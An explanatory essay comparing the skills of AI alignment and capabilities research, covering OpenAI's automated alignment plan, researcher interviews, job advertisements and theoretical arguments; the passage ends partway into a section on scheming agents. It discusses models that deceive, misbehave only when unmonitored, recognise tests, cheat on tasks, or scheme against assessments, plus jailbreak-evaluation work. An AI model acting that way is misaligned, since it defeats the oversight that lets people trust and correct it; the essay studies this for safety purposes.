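# How far the skills of AI alignment research can be separated from those of AI capabilities research

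## The question and where it came from

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more able, or cheaper to train and run. The two share many tools and methods, and since 2022 some AI developers have planned to hand much of the alignment work over to AI systems. Whether that would help depends partly on how far the skills can be separated, because training an AI system to be a good alignment researcher may also make it a good capabilities researcher.

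### The two kinds of research

Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, described the alignment problem in plain terms as the difficulty of making sure that an AI system does what humans want. Alignment research is one part of AI safety research, which also covers problems such as criminal misuse.

Most of the research at issue concerns language models, programs with billions of adjustable numbers that take in a text and predict how it continues. Developers build them in two stages. In pretraining, the model works through a very large amount of text while an algorithm adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards, for instance on examples of good answers or on people's ratings. It can take much less computing than pretraining. For InstructGPT, an early model that followed instructions, OpenAI's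 *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reports that post-training used under 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. Much post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. It might write code, run it, read the output and choose the next step, with little human help.

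Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Jan Leike, who then co-led an alignment team at OpenAI, gave an example in an interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. OpenAI researchers had found a neuron, one of a model's many small computing units, that became active on text about Canada. Because this was only a correlation, Leike explained, researchers have to test it by writing new texts about Canada and others about related subjects, seeing which ones activate the neuron, and then editing a text to see whether the neuron stops activating.

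One alignment project described in OpenAI's 2022 document addresses a weakness in human ratings. People overlook flaws in long or difficult answers, so a model trained on their ratings may learn to tell them what they want to hear. OpenAI trained a model to write critical comments on its own outputs and showed the comments to human evaluators. On a summarization task, the comments helped evaluators find 50% more flaws on average. They also helped with plausible but wrong summaries that OpenAI had asked people to write.

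In a typical capabilities project, researchers look for a way to pretrain an equally good model with less computation. They change one thing, such as the mix of training texts, and train a series of small models with and without the change. They then compare the scores and apply whatever works to a large training run.

Alignment and capabilities research differ in purpose, but some research serves both purposes. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide written mainly for capabilities researchers, lists a dozen or so topics that do. One is factual accuracy, since a model that invents fewer facts is both better aligned with its users' wishes and more useful. The guide's working definition of alignment is also broad, and includes reliability and ways of governing how AI systems behave. Any estimate of how much the two fields overlap therefore depends on how broadly one defines alignment.

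### Skills, results and training

The claim that alignment and capabilities research overlap covers three separate questions: whether they use the same skills, whether the results of one help the other, and whether a developer can train a model to be good at one but not the other. People can easily mistake an answer to any one of these for an answer to all three.

The Canada neuron shows how skills and results can part. The finding is of no obvious use to anyone who wants a stronger model, since knowing which unit responds to Canada doesn't make pretraining cheaper or raise a benchmark score. But consider what it takes to establish such a finding. Someone has to run a model over many texts and record the activity inside it, notice a pattern, doubt the pattern, devise control texts that would expose a coincidence, and write code that does all this without a hidden bug. A team comparing two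 pretraining recipes needs people who can do most of the same things. (Some interpretability findings have been useful to capabilities researchers. This one is just a clean case.)

Research results can also have effects that the researchers didn't intend. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* gives reinforcement learning from human feedback as the most prominent example of alignment work that also improved capabilities. Such gains in capability or efficiency are called spillovers from safety work. Once a method is public, other developers can use it whether or not they have the skills it took to invent it. So neither large spillovers nor their absence would show whether alignment and capabilities research require the same skills.

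The question about training is the least obvious, because facts about human researchers don't settle it. Suppose nine-tenths of the skills are shared and a model already has them, but it is poor at judging whether an alignment experiment tests what it is meant to test. Training aimed at that weakness could improve its alignment research a good deal and its capabilities research hardly at all. But if the model can only learn this judgement by getting better at spotting bad arguments in general, the training would improve all its work, even though the lessons came entirely from alignment. To find out which would happen, someone has to train a model and test it on both kinds of research.

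Ability also differs from willingness. A developer can train a model to decline capabilities work, or block requests for it, without changing the underlying skill. That affects who benefits from the skill and may matter a lot in practice, but it is a different question from whether the skills themselves can be separated.

The training differential is how much more a given course of training improves an AI system at alignment research than at capabilities research. It is zero if the system improves equally at both, and negative if it improves more at capabilities research. It depends on both the training and the system, so the same training could produce a large differential in one model and none in another that had already learned the material. Because the differential measures improvement rather than level of skill, it can be positive even for a model that is far better at capabilities research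 than at alignment research.

### From differential technological development to AI researchers

People hoped to speed up the safer of two kinds of progress before language models existed. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that people probably cannot prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that they can influence how fast different technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. He proposed "differential technological development", which means trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to Bostrom's paper but says the concept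 is older.

Bostrom also considered advances that help attack and defence equally. He counted them as neutral for security unless responsible countries make them, in which case they do some good by adding to those countries' lead over potential enemies. An AI research assistant with a training differential of zero would be a roughly similar case, and people debating such assistants have tended to make the same exception. The assistant's effect on safety then depends in large part on who has it and what they do with their lead.

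Twenty years later, in *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a proposal for research funders and regulators. They used low-emission energy as a precedent and thought AI was among the most promising fields for the approach. They said it could work in practice only if someone can foresee or identify what a technology will do and someone can change the relative timing of technologies. They judged that both conditions can sometimes be met, and kept them in the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

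AI research assistants make both conditions harder to meet, because a single system might produce both the safety work and the capabilities work. A funder can pay for a vaccine without paying for a weapon, since the two are separate. To favour one kind of work from an AI research assistant, a developer would have to either change what the system is good at, which is where the training differential matters, or control who uses it and for what.

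In August 2022, OpenAI set an explicit goal of building an AI system that does alignment research. Its plan, by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, was to train AI systems with human feedback, train them to help people evaluate other systems, and train them to do alignment research. The three argued for the last part on the grounds that nobody knew a solution to alignment that would keep working however capable AI became, and that finding one was likely to be very difficult. OpenAI could pursue the more modest goal of a system that makes faster and better progress on alignment than people do. People would increasingly review research instead of producing it, and Leike, Schulman and Wu believed that reviewing it is substantially easier. The AI systems would then work with people to make their own successors better aligned. OpenAI said at the time that its models weren't yet capable enough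 for this.

The plan argued that alignment research needs only "narrower" AI systems, with human-level ability in the relevant domains, and that these should be easier to align than general-purpose ones. It also noted that many alignment research tasks are language or coding tasks. Coding is just as relevant to capabilities research, so a system can be narrow compared with a general intelligence and still cover most of what a capabilities team needs. The plan's list of limitations included the risk that the least capable models able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned, but not the possibility that the same models would speed up capabilities research.

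Critics of OpenAI's alignment plan raised the question. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put it most directly, calling it highly unlikely that anyone would find a way to build an assistant useful for alignment research but not for AI research in general. If OpenAI trains an assistant that helps its alignment team with hard problems in interpretability, could the rest of the company use the same model to build more powerful AI faster? If so, how much faster, and would the company use it that way?

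The author then makes a stronger claim, that it would be surprising if an assistant helped safety research more than AI development, because building an aligned advanced AI is probably much harder than building an unaligned one. This doesn't follow as easily as the first point. An assistant could raise the output of alignment researchers by a larger factor than that of capabilities researchers and still leave them further from finishing, because they have more work to do. The author allows that even a tool that sped up capabilities research more might do good on balance, depending on what the subproblems of alignment turn out to be like.

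In March 2022, before the plan came out, Leike granted on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, that a system close in design to a useful alignment assistant might accelerate AI progress faster than alignment progress. He answered, in a passage quoted in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, that by the time AI contributes much to alignment research, the automation of machine-learning research will already be under way. Building the alignment assistant might then leave the overall pace of AI unchanged. The critic replied that this explains why the acceleration would happen anyway, but not why it would be fine. On the critic's reading, Leike needed alignment to reduce performance only a little, or OpenAI to have both a large lead and the discipline to hold back.

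By July 2023 OpenAI had set up a team to build the automated alignment researcher, and Filan pressed Leike on the subject again. This time Leike said he expected the field at large to automate designing and running experiments. His team's job was to automate the rest, such as deciding which experiments would advance alignment. In effect, he was aiming for a positive training differential.

Leike also had an argument that works without one. Far more people work on making AI more capable than on aligning it, so if AI systems automate shared tasks and "both communities benefit equally", the smaller community gains more. Whether that holds depends on what "equally" means. Suppose there are 10 alignment researchers and 100 capabilities researchers. If AI adds the equivalent of 100 workers to each group, alignment research grows elevenfold and capabilities research only doubles. If AI instead makes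 every researcher ten times as productive, the ratio between the groups stays at one to ten. Leike's argument holds only in something like the first case, which requires a company to give the alignment group far more computing power per person.

In 2026, AI laboratories report that agents already do part of their research, so developers are now choosing what to train these agents on and who can use them. If training can improve agents' skill at alignment research much more than their skill at capabilities research, developers can favour alignment research through their choice of training. If the difference stays near zero, developers who want to favour alignment research will have to do so through how they allocate access and computing power.

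## The skills each kind of research uses

Most of the evidence about what alignment and capabilities researchers do at work comes from interviews, job advertisements, and one company's study of its own staff. The company study covers both groups but reports few results by team. Each of the other sources covers only one group, and the interviewers asked the two groups different questions.

### Interviews, a staff study and advertisements

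Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D*, asking each to describe their daily work in an hour-long interview. He looked for people who had designed better architectures or algorithms, improved models after pretraining, or helped to build large models. Four had worked on large language models, three mainly on training and one on evaluation. The other four worked on post-training, architectures and algorithms, and interpretability. The sample therefore leans heavily towards capabilities research.

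On the safety side, MATS, a mentorship programme for new AI safety researchers, has twice asked employers what they need. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, policy experts and others. In late 2025 MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and described the result as a synthesis of impressions. Both rounds were about whom safety organisations want to hire, whereas Owen came closer to asking researchers how they spend their working time.

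The company study, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), is from the maker of the Claude models. It draws on a survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them, and 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The survey wasn't anonymous, and people with strong views on Claude may have been more likely to respond. Respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* gave their team and how their role was split between research and engineering, but the headline figures combine all respondents.

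Anthropic also advertises for both kinds of researcher. Its listings *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* and *Research Engineer, Pre-training* each include duties, requirements and sample projects. The company was still hiring for both in 2026, when job boards carried *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, Pre-training* in April and *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* in June. The June listing has the same sample projects and requirements as the earlier alignment listing.

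### The work they have in common

Owen's interviewees described research as a loop. A researcher forms a hypothesis, plans an experiment, writes a first version of the code, fixes it, runs it and interprets the results, which suggest the next hypothesis. One loop can also start inside another. For example, someone testing a new architecture might get a strange result, guess at the cause, and run a small experiment to check the guess before going back to the original question. Seven of the eight interviewees also mentioned reading, and six mentioned communication.

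Hardly anything in this description depends on whether the researcher wants a stronger model or a safer one. One interviewee told Owen about seeing a large model do something odd and reducing it to a very simple example to find out why, and an interpretability researcher could give the same account.

All eight said that engineering and debugging take a lot of time. One had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, which saves computation by having a model relate each word to only some of the others. Another estimated that debugging takes about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the first failure as debugging. Six stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses are very important, but their descriptions suggest that these take relatively little time.

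Safety teams at the large AI companies want people who are good at much the same experimental loop. yams and colleagues sort safety researchers into three types. Iterators run many experiments quickly and learn from each one. Connectors link experiments to theory and come up with new research agendas. Amplifiers mainly manage people and projects. The companies' safety teams had a backlog of experiments and most wanted experienced Iterators with a strong machine-learning background. Almost every role at these companies also required very strong software skills, because new hires have to work in enormous codebases.

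Nearly all Iterators had already proven themselves outside AI safety, often as engineers in industry or academia. Their success in both kinds of work is better evidence of shared skill than similar job descriptions would be. But an Iterator hired from the general talent pool can need six months or more to build up knowledge of the field, according to yams and colleagues.

The two advertisements are consistent with this. Anthropic wants candidates for the alignment post to have significant software, machine-learning or research engineering experience and some experience of empirical AI research, but only "some familiarity" with technical safety research. It wants candidates for the pretraining post to have strong software engineering skills, knowledge of Python and a deep-learning framework, and familiarity with large-scale machine learning. Both jobs involve designing and running experiments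 on language models, and both advertisements list reinforcement learning and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, as extras. However, the advertisements show only what Anthropic wants on the first day, and it may expect to teach the safety-specific skills on the job.

The Claude Code transcripts are limited evidence of the skills each field needs, because they show what people hand to Claude, which can differ a lot from what they do themselves. Building new features made up 54.6% of the pretraining team's use in August 2025, and much of that was running extra experiments. The Alignment and Safety team stood out for front-end development, often to make charts of its data, but this was only 7.5% of its use, and the post-training team was almost level at 7.4%. Anthropic found that staff often used Claude for work outside their own expertise and tended to keep high-level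 thinking and design for themselves. The 7.5% is therefore weak evidence of whether alignment researchers need to be good at front-end development, and the skills that most distinguish the two fields may be the hardest to see in the transcripts.

### Eight research skills compared

The comparison also draws on Anthropic's advertisement *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)*, for a job on the team that trains the company's production models. The ratings in the table are judgements based on the interviews and advertisements, since none of these sources measured how much either group uses a skill.

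| Skill | Alignment research | Capabilities research | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and judging papers | Heavy use | Heavy use | Seven of eight interviewees in Owen; yams and colleagues on how Connectors develop. Both cover reading more than judging. |
| Choosing questions | Heavy use, and good people are scarce | Heavy use, though it takes little time | MATS on research taste; six of eight interviewees in Owen |
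| Designing experiments | Heavy use | Heavy use | Duties listed by Anthropic for alignment and by Anthropic for pretraining; Owen |
| Machine-learning engineering | Heavy use | Heavy use | All eight interviewees in Owen; yams and colleagues on the software bar; the advertisements |
| Running large training jobs | Light use, except when putting methods into production | Heavy use in pretraining, light in small-scale work | Scaling post at Anthropic; two of eight interviewees in Owen |
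| Analysing results | Heavy use | Heavy use | Owen for capabilities; thinner for alignment, mainly yams and colleagues on Iterators |
| Building evaluations | Heavy use | Moderate use | Sample projects at Anthropic; evaluation infrastructure in the scaling post at Anthropic |
| Conceptual argument | Heavy use by Connectors, moderate by others | Some use, hard to compare | yams and colleagues; a few remarks in Owen |

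On this reading, five of the eight skills are shared. The other three differ to some degree, and each for its own reason.

Running large training jobs is the clearest example of a skill specific to capabilities research. The engineers described in Anthropic's scaling post trace faults through every layer of the system, from broken hardware and networking to the behaviour of the training run. They are on call when a production model is in training, sometimes on evenings and weekends. The company tells applicants that the knowledge gained in this work can't easily be transferred. One of Owen's interviewees supports this, saying that much of their work was dealing with problems in large computing clusters, which a typical research paper wouldn't mention. If so, language models have had less chance to learn this skill from published text than to learn ordinary coding.

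But this difference is partly one of scale. Interviewees who did capabilities research with small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task. Some safety staff also work on production systems. MATS found that the leading AI companies separate safety research from implementation, where engineers build a safety method into a live product. These engineers have to reduce harmful outputs, for example, without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Companies fill these posts largely from their existing engineering staff, which suggests that someone who can build a product model can usually do this safety work too.

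Both groups build evaluations, but they try to find out different things. A pretraining engineer mostly needs to know whether a model has improved. The sample projects for the alignment post include training language models to subvert Anthropic's safety techniques, to see how well the techniques hold up. They also include building tools to evaluate new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Both projects require the researcher to think like an opponent. This skill distinguishes alignment research from capabilities research, but it isn't unique to alignment, since some security engineers already have it.

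The strongest evidence that alignment research uses a distinct skill concerns conceptual argument. yams and colleagues judged that hiring Connectors from the general population is nearly impossible, because the best training for reasoning about AI safety is spending a lot of time doing it. Study and experiments alone aren't enough, and people also seem to need regular debate with others in the field. If that is right, someone could spend ten years improving pretraining methods without getting much better at conceptual argument about AI safety.

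There are two reasons for some caution about how far conceptual skill sets alignment research apart. Only a few of the MATS interviewees thought that a general intelligence measure, or even a programming test, would pick out good Connectors, but their view is what one would expect if conceptual skill were mostly general ability applied to safety. Also, few organisations wanted to hire a Connector in 2024. Most small ones already had a founder with an agenda and needed people to carry it out, so conceptual skill was only a small part of the work that alignment employers were hiring for.

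That balance may be changing. By late 2025, most of the technical organisations MATS spoke to expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine experiments. If they are right, then as agents do more of the coding, the skills people still supply would be less evenly shared than those Owen's interviewees described in 2024. This is a forecast by employers, and MATS hasn't formally checked how its 2024 findings held up.

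Choosing questions is harder to classify than the table suggests. Research taste is the ability to spot promising directions, scope projects and set priorities without constant guidance. MATS calls it perhaps the most essential and elusive skill for technical safety work. One of Owen's interviewees said something similar about capabilities research, where a poor choice of topic at the start can make the whole project fail. Both fields therefore need taste, but the interviews did not test whether taste in one carries over to the other. According to yams and colleagues, Iterators develop it by running many experiments and taking part in wider discussion of AI safety. Capabilities researchers also run many experiments, but they don't necessarily take part in that discussion.

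### Two projects side by side

In one hypothetical but fairly ordinary project, an alignment researcher wants to build a detector that flags a model's deceptive answers by reading the model's internal activity. In another, a capabilities researcher wants to tune a reinforcement-learning method so that the trained model scores higher on a mathematics benchmark.

1. Reading earlier work. The alignment researcher needs papers on lying and on the insides of models, and the capabilities researcher needs papers on reinforcement learning. Both have to notice when a published result rests on one lucky run. Shared.

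2. Setting the target. The capabilities researcher has one already, the benchmark score. The alignment researcher must first decide what counts as deceptive. A model that gives a wrong answer because it doesn't know better is mistaken, so the detector should respond only when the model has the right answer and gives a different one to mislead. Specific to alignment.

3. Collecting examples. The alignment researcher asks the model a few thousand factual questions, keeps those it reliably gets right, and asks them again with a reason to mislead, such as playing a salesman who hides a fault. The capabilities researcher gathers problems with known answers and removes any that also appear in the test. Writing the scripts and cleaning the data are shared. Deciding which answers to label as deceptive is specific to alignment.

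4. Writing and fixing the code. For each answer, the alignment researcher's code stores a list of numbers *h* that describes the model's internal activity. It then looks for weights *w* and a constant *b* such that σ(*w·h + b*) comes out near 1 for deceptive answers and near 0 for honest ones, where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The capabilities researcher's code changes how strongly each scored answer adjusts the model. The two researchers use the same language and libraries, and both will lose days to bugs that produce wrong numbers without any error message, which one of Owen's interviewees described as much the harder sort. Shared.

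5. Running the experiments. Fitting the detector takes minutes on one machine. Tuning the training method takes dozens of small training runs and then, if it works, a large one on hundreds of chips, some of which may fail partway through. The small runs are shared. The large one is specific to capabilities research.

6. Ruling out other explanations. The detector may have learned to recognise the salesman and not the deception, so the alignment researcher tries it on salesmen who tell the truth. The benchmark gain may come from luck or from extra computation, so the capabilities researcher repeats the runs from different random starting points and gives the old method the same computing budget. Shared, although each researcher has to know the usual traps in their own field.

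7. Working out what the numbers mean. Say the benchmark score rises from 60% to 62% on 500 problems. The sampling error on each score is about 2.2 percentage points, so the rise could easily be chance. Say the detector catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If one answer in a thousand is deceptive, then out of 100,000 answers it catches 95 deceptive ones and flags 999 honest ones, and fewer than one flag in ten is correct. Shared.

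8. Deciding what the result is worth. A higher score on new problems is most of what the capabilities researcher wanted, though it may not hold for larger models. The alignment researcher has only tested deception that she asked for. Whether the detector would catch a model that deceives for reasons of its own is a question she has to argue about, since she has no confirmed cases to check it on. Specific to alignment.

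Four of the steps are fully shared, and two more are partly shared. The overlap is probably even larger when measured in hours. If Owen's interviewees are typical, most of a project's time goes into writing and fixing code, and an assistant that got better at this would speed up both researchers. The two steps that only alignment research needs might take a few days in total, but they largely determine whether the detector is useful. With a careless definition of deception, the alignment researcher could do everything else well and still build a detector that accurately identifies salesmen instead of deception.

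Other pairs of projects would overlap more or less than this one. One sample project in Anthropic's alignment advertisement is to run reinforcement-learning experiments with several models to test AI debate, in which models argue against each other so that a judge can evaluate their claims. Much of the engineering would closely resemble the capabilities researcher's. A theorist working out what it would mean for a model to hold a belief would have much less in common with the capabilities researcher, perhaps only the reading.

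### Job titles, self-reports and knowledge

Job labels are a poor guide to the kind of research involved. Anthropic advertises a post for research on reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. It offers the chance to work on some of the most important open problems in AI alignment, and says the work should improve both capabilities and safety. Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Scientist/Engineer, Honesty* places the job in an alignment team, but the task is to improve factual accuracy, which serves both purposes. Conversely, the sample projects for the pretraining post include interactive visualisations of model internals, which sounds like interpretability, and Anthropic hopes for applicants who want to align models with human values.

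Comparing "alignment staff" with "capabilities staff" by job title will therefore show more overlap than exists between the most distinct forms of the two kinds of work. The advertisements also come from a single company that presents nearly all its work as part of a safety mission, which probably makes the two kinds of job look even more alike.

People's accounts of their own work can also be inaccurate. When METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, tested experienced developers on codebases they knew well, the developers overestimated how much AI had sped them up, as Anthropic acknowledges in discussing its own survey. If people misjudge their own speed, they are unlikely to know exactly how they spend their hours. Owen suggests measuring this by recording researchers' screens. If a company did so separately for its alignment and capabilities teams, outsiders would learn more than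 they would from another round of interviews.

Even with perfect records of how researchers spend their time, we couldn't tell how much of the difference between the fields is skill and how much is knowledge. Ruling out other explanations takes the same habit of mind in both of the invented projects, but the alignment researcher has to know that detectors respond to role-play, and the capabilities researcher has to know that small tuning gains often disappear at scale. Some of the six months that an incoming Iterator may need is presumably spent learning facts like these.

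The balance could be quite different for an AI system, because a language model has probably been trained on much of the published work in both fields. A knowledge gap that takes a person months to close may already be small for the model. Closing any gap that remains is one of the more plausible ways to get a positive training differential. For example, a model that learns how deception detectors are known to fail becomes more useful to an alignment researcher but hardly more useful to a capabilities researcher, even if both use every skill involved.

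## Arguments that alignment research needs further skills

Interviews and job advertisements show that alignment researchers now mostly do engineering and experiments. The field could still need skills that this evidence misses, for instance because few employers hire for them yet. Four theoretical arguments support this possibility. Their premises are that alignment researchers look for rare failures, that people can judge some of their work only by thinking about it, that the most direct tests would be dangerous, and that safety conclusions rest on evidence whose errors tend to be correlated. Only the argument about rare failures was originally about the nature of alignment research. The other three are about whether AI systems can take over the work, so applying them to the skills researchers need takes an extra step.

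### Rare failures and average performance

In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo (2024) is wary of dividing research into alignment and capabilities. He thinks the words fit AI systems better than they fit research, because a big discovery about neural networks will probably be useful in many ways. He proposes sorting research instead by whether researchers study a model's internal cognition or only its behaviour, and by whether they want to improve its average performance or prevent its worst behaviour.

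Ngo argues that most machine-learning research aims to improve average performance, whereas alignment researchers mainly want to prevent misbehaviour that may be very rare and may occur mostly when the model predicts that it won't be caught. He grants that the two aims overlap but expects the work to look fairly different. He compares the situation to cybersecurity. Ideally, every software engineer would build security into the design, but in practice highly secure systems take "a different skillset" and are rarely built unless a team makes security its main priority.

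Improving a model's average performance means lowering its mean loss, a measure of how badly it does, over inputs drawn from some typical collection, while improving its worst case means lowering the maximum loss over every input it could meet. Suppose a model does something disastrous on one input in 100,000. Fixing this hardly changes the mean. A researcher who tries 10,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure, because (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90, and would need about 300,000 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the model misbehaves only when its input suggests that it is unmonitored, even millions of ordinary tests might not reveal the problem. A researcher then has to guess what situation would trigger the behaviour and build a convincing version of it.

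Ngo admits that nobody is very good at worst-case work yet. People who attack a model to find its flaws can find only what they are clever enough to look for, and a mathematical proof of safety would need significant breakthroughs. *My research methodology* describes a still more demanding version of this work. The goal is a competitive training algorithm for which researchers can't come up with any plausible story of how it would produce a model that strategically deceives people and resists correction. Researchers working this way have to be good at inventing such stories, which is a very different skill from improving a benchmark score.

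But security engineers also hunt for the one input that breaks a system, and reliability engineers plan for rare combinations of faults that never show up in an average, as Ngo acknowledges in making the comparison. This kind of work still differs from capabilities research, but training a model to do it looks more feasible. People have published a great deal about breaking software, and an attack on a program usually either works or fails, so a model has both examples to learn from and a clear test of success.

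It is less clear how well this would transfer to alignment. A flawed program usually doesn't detect that it is being tested, but a language model may recognise a test from small details of wording, which the test's designer has to anticipate. Security researchers have faced a simple form of this problem, because some malicious programs hide their harmful behaviour in a test environment.

Using Ngo's argument to measure overlap is also somewhat circular, because he defines alignment research as work close to one corner of his table, where researchers study cognition and worry about the worst case. His central example is agent foundations, which is theoretical work on the nature of agents. Capabilities research is in the opposite corner, with scaling, the training of ever larger models. Work at these two extremes requires different skills almost by definition. Training on human feedback and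 much of the other work that alignment teams hire for fall between them.

### Scores, experiments and argument

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people judge the results. Most of his categories include examples from both capabilities and alignment research.

| Kind of task | How people judge it | In capabilities research | In alignment research |
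|---|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | A clear score improves | Predicting internet text more accurately | Reducing how often a model flatters users or cheats on tasks |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions, mathematics | Interpreting results and choosing the next experiment | Testing whether auditors can find a model's hidden objective |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Little, though long-range plans might qualify | Describing threats, defining agency, setting overall strategy |

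His standard example of a score is cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log *p* over all the words in a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A lower figure means better prediction, and anyone can check it. Capabilities research has many measures like this, and people often credit them for its fast progress.

Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly good record of judging normal science, because they can test ideas against experiments or check the mathematics. He counts much of alignment research as normal science. In one of his examples, a model that researchers trained to write insecure code became misaligned in other ways too. Alignment researchers have some advantages over biologists, since they can inspect and alter a model's insides and run experiments at computer speed. Their experiments also often need less computing power than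 capabilities experiments. He thinks the record is much weaker in philosophy, politics and predictions about the distant future, where people keep disagreeing and experiments don't settle the matter. This is why the conceptual part of alignment research worries him most.

Carlsmith classes research as conceptual by the methods available for evaluating it, regardless of the cognitive skills that produced it, so his definition gives no grounds for concluding that alignment research needs a conceptual ability that capabilities research does without. Relativity was an enormous conceptual achievement, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in his sense because physicists could check it with mathematics and observation. He also says that capabilities research, like any other empirical science, takes creativity, taste and skill at forming hypotheses. A researcher who asks whether a measurement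 shows what everyone assumes it shows is thinking conceptually, even if they can then answer the question with a quick experiment.

*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* takes this point further. Capabilities researchers may only have to improve a metric, but they must first choose the right one. They can accidentally train on the test questions, or pick a benchmark that makes their method look good but predicts little about real use. Other sciences have this problem too. Neuroscientists, for example, often describe their field as rich in data and poor in theory. On this view, great new ideas and good ordinary projects in any field require much the same ability, and alignment research just needs more of it.

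That seems about right as a claim about skills, but it still leaves a difference of degree, which could matter a lot to someone building a research assistant. The post acknowledges that if models don't get much better at taste and conceptual thinking, they will probably speed up capabilities research somewhat more than safety research.

The size of the difference depends on how much conceptual research alignment needs, which people disagree about sharply. Some hold that aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would require understanding it as thoroughly as rocket engineers understand rockets, and that experiments can't provide this understanding. Carlsmith replies by asking how much untestable research went into rockets or nuclear reactors. He is cautiously optimistic that mostly empirical work can get people as far as AI systems that match the best alignment researchers,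 although he expects the full path to a safe superintelligence to need more. Some questions also shift from conceptual to empirical over time. Researchers could once only argue about whether models might deceive their trainers, but they can now test parts of that question on real models.

Carlsmith is also unsure whether conceptual research will be harder to automate. In 2025 he judged models to be already decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates, and a system can learn to argue without waiting for experiments to finish. But he thinks someone will always have to combine varied evidence into an accurate estimate of risk before relying on a powerful system, and he considers this work at least partly conceptual.

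### Tests that nobody can safely run

In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin (2026) starts from the feedback that a task offers. He wrote the piece for colleagues on the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Although he says very little of it is new, the piece is useful because it combines the steps into one argument.

Feedback can be direct or safe, but there is often a trade-off between the two. Giving a new drug to a patient tests it directly but could kill the patient, while testing it in a petri dish harms nobody but may reveal little about its effects on the human body. Griffin thinks capabilities research has feedback that is both reasonably direct and reasonably safe. A research idea may be hard to judge on its own, but a good one eventually improves benchmark scores, and a good product makes money. The direct test of a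 superintelligence's alignment would be to deploy it and see whether a catastrophe follows. If one did, nobody could adjust the training and try again. Safe substitutes, such as asking people whether a piece of alignment research looks good, may reward the wrong thing. Alignment research might therefore be slower to automate than capabilities research, even if the alignment problem has a solution.

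Griffin argues only that measuring a gain in AI capabilities isn't the dangerous part. He doesn't say that making AI more capable is safe, since the result could be a dangerous system. A comment on Ngo's post similarly distinguishes "fragile" methods, which work if people can tolerate failures and repair the system after each one, from "robust" methods, which they need if they can't tolerate even one. In Carlsmith's example of the same contrast, a team can restart a training run ruined by an AI assistant's cheating, but people might not get a second chance after a serious flaw in the case for a system's safety.

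*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* answers part of this well. Only the final goal of safety research, a safe superintelligence, is unusually hard to check. People can judge whether a safety paper is technically correct, whether others build on it, and whether a tool works under the assumptions of its subfield, with about the same difficulty as elsewhere. Developers in every field have to train AI on substitutes for the outcome they want. They can't train a medical AI by waiting to see whether each proposal cures Alzheimer's disease. Even in machine learning, waiting for the next major model before telling an AI researcher whether its idea was good would take far too long.

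So the argument doesn't show that alignment is uniquely hard to train for. It is stronger when applied to how researchers learn which substitutes to trust. Medical researchers eventually learn from clinical trials which laboratory results predicted recovery well, and later researchers can use that knowledge. Alignment researchers can do the same for models too weak to cause a disaster, but they can't safely check beforehand whether a measure that works on those models will also work on a much more capable one. How strong the argument is therefore depends on how much models change between generations. It hardly applies to failures that developers can observe safely today, such as a chatbot agreeing with whatever the user says.

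Alignment researchers also have to judge how far to trust an indirect measurement, without ever getting the kind of answer that would improve their judgement. Capabilities researchers rely on indirect measurements too when they use small models to predict what a large one will do, but they then train the large model and learn whether the prediction was right.

### How honest research could give a misleading safety assessment

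Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, build these worries into a longer argument about AI agents that do alignment research. They work at the same institute as Griffin and credit him with a substantial contribution to the paper's core content, so the two works don't give independent support to the conclusion. They ask what could go wrong without any sabotage, and assume that the agents they start with aren't scheming, that is, covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

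They imagine a developer with a series of agents, each more capable than the one before. Agent *N* works with human researchers on how to align Agent *N*+1. Together they then produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent *N*+1 isn't scheming, given the evidence. The estimate should be calibrated, so that across many assessments of 95%, about 95 in every 100 agents turn out not to be scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent *N*+1, which then helps to assess Agent *N*+2.

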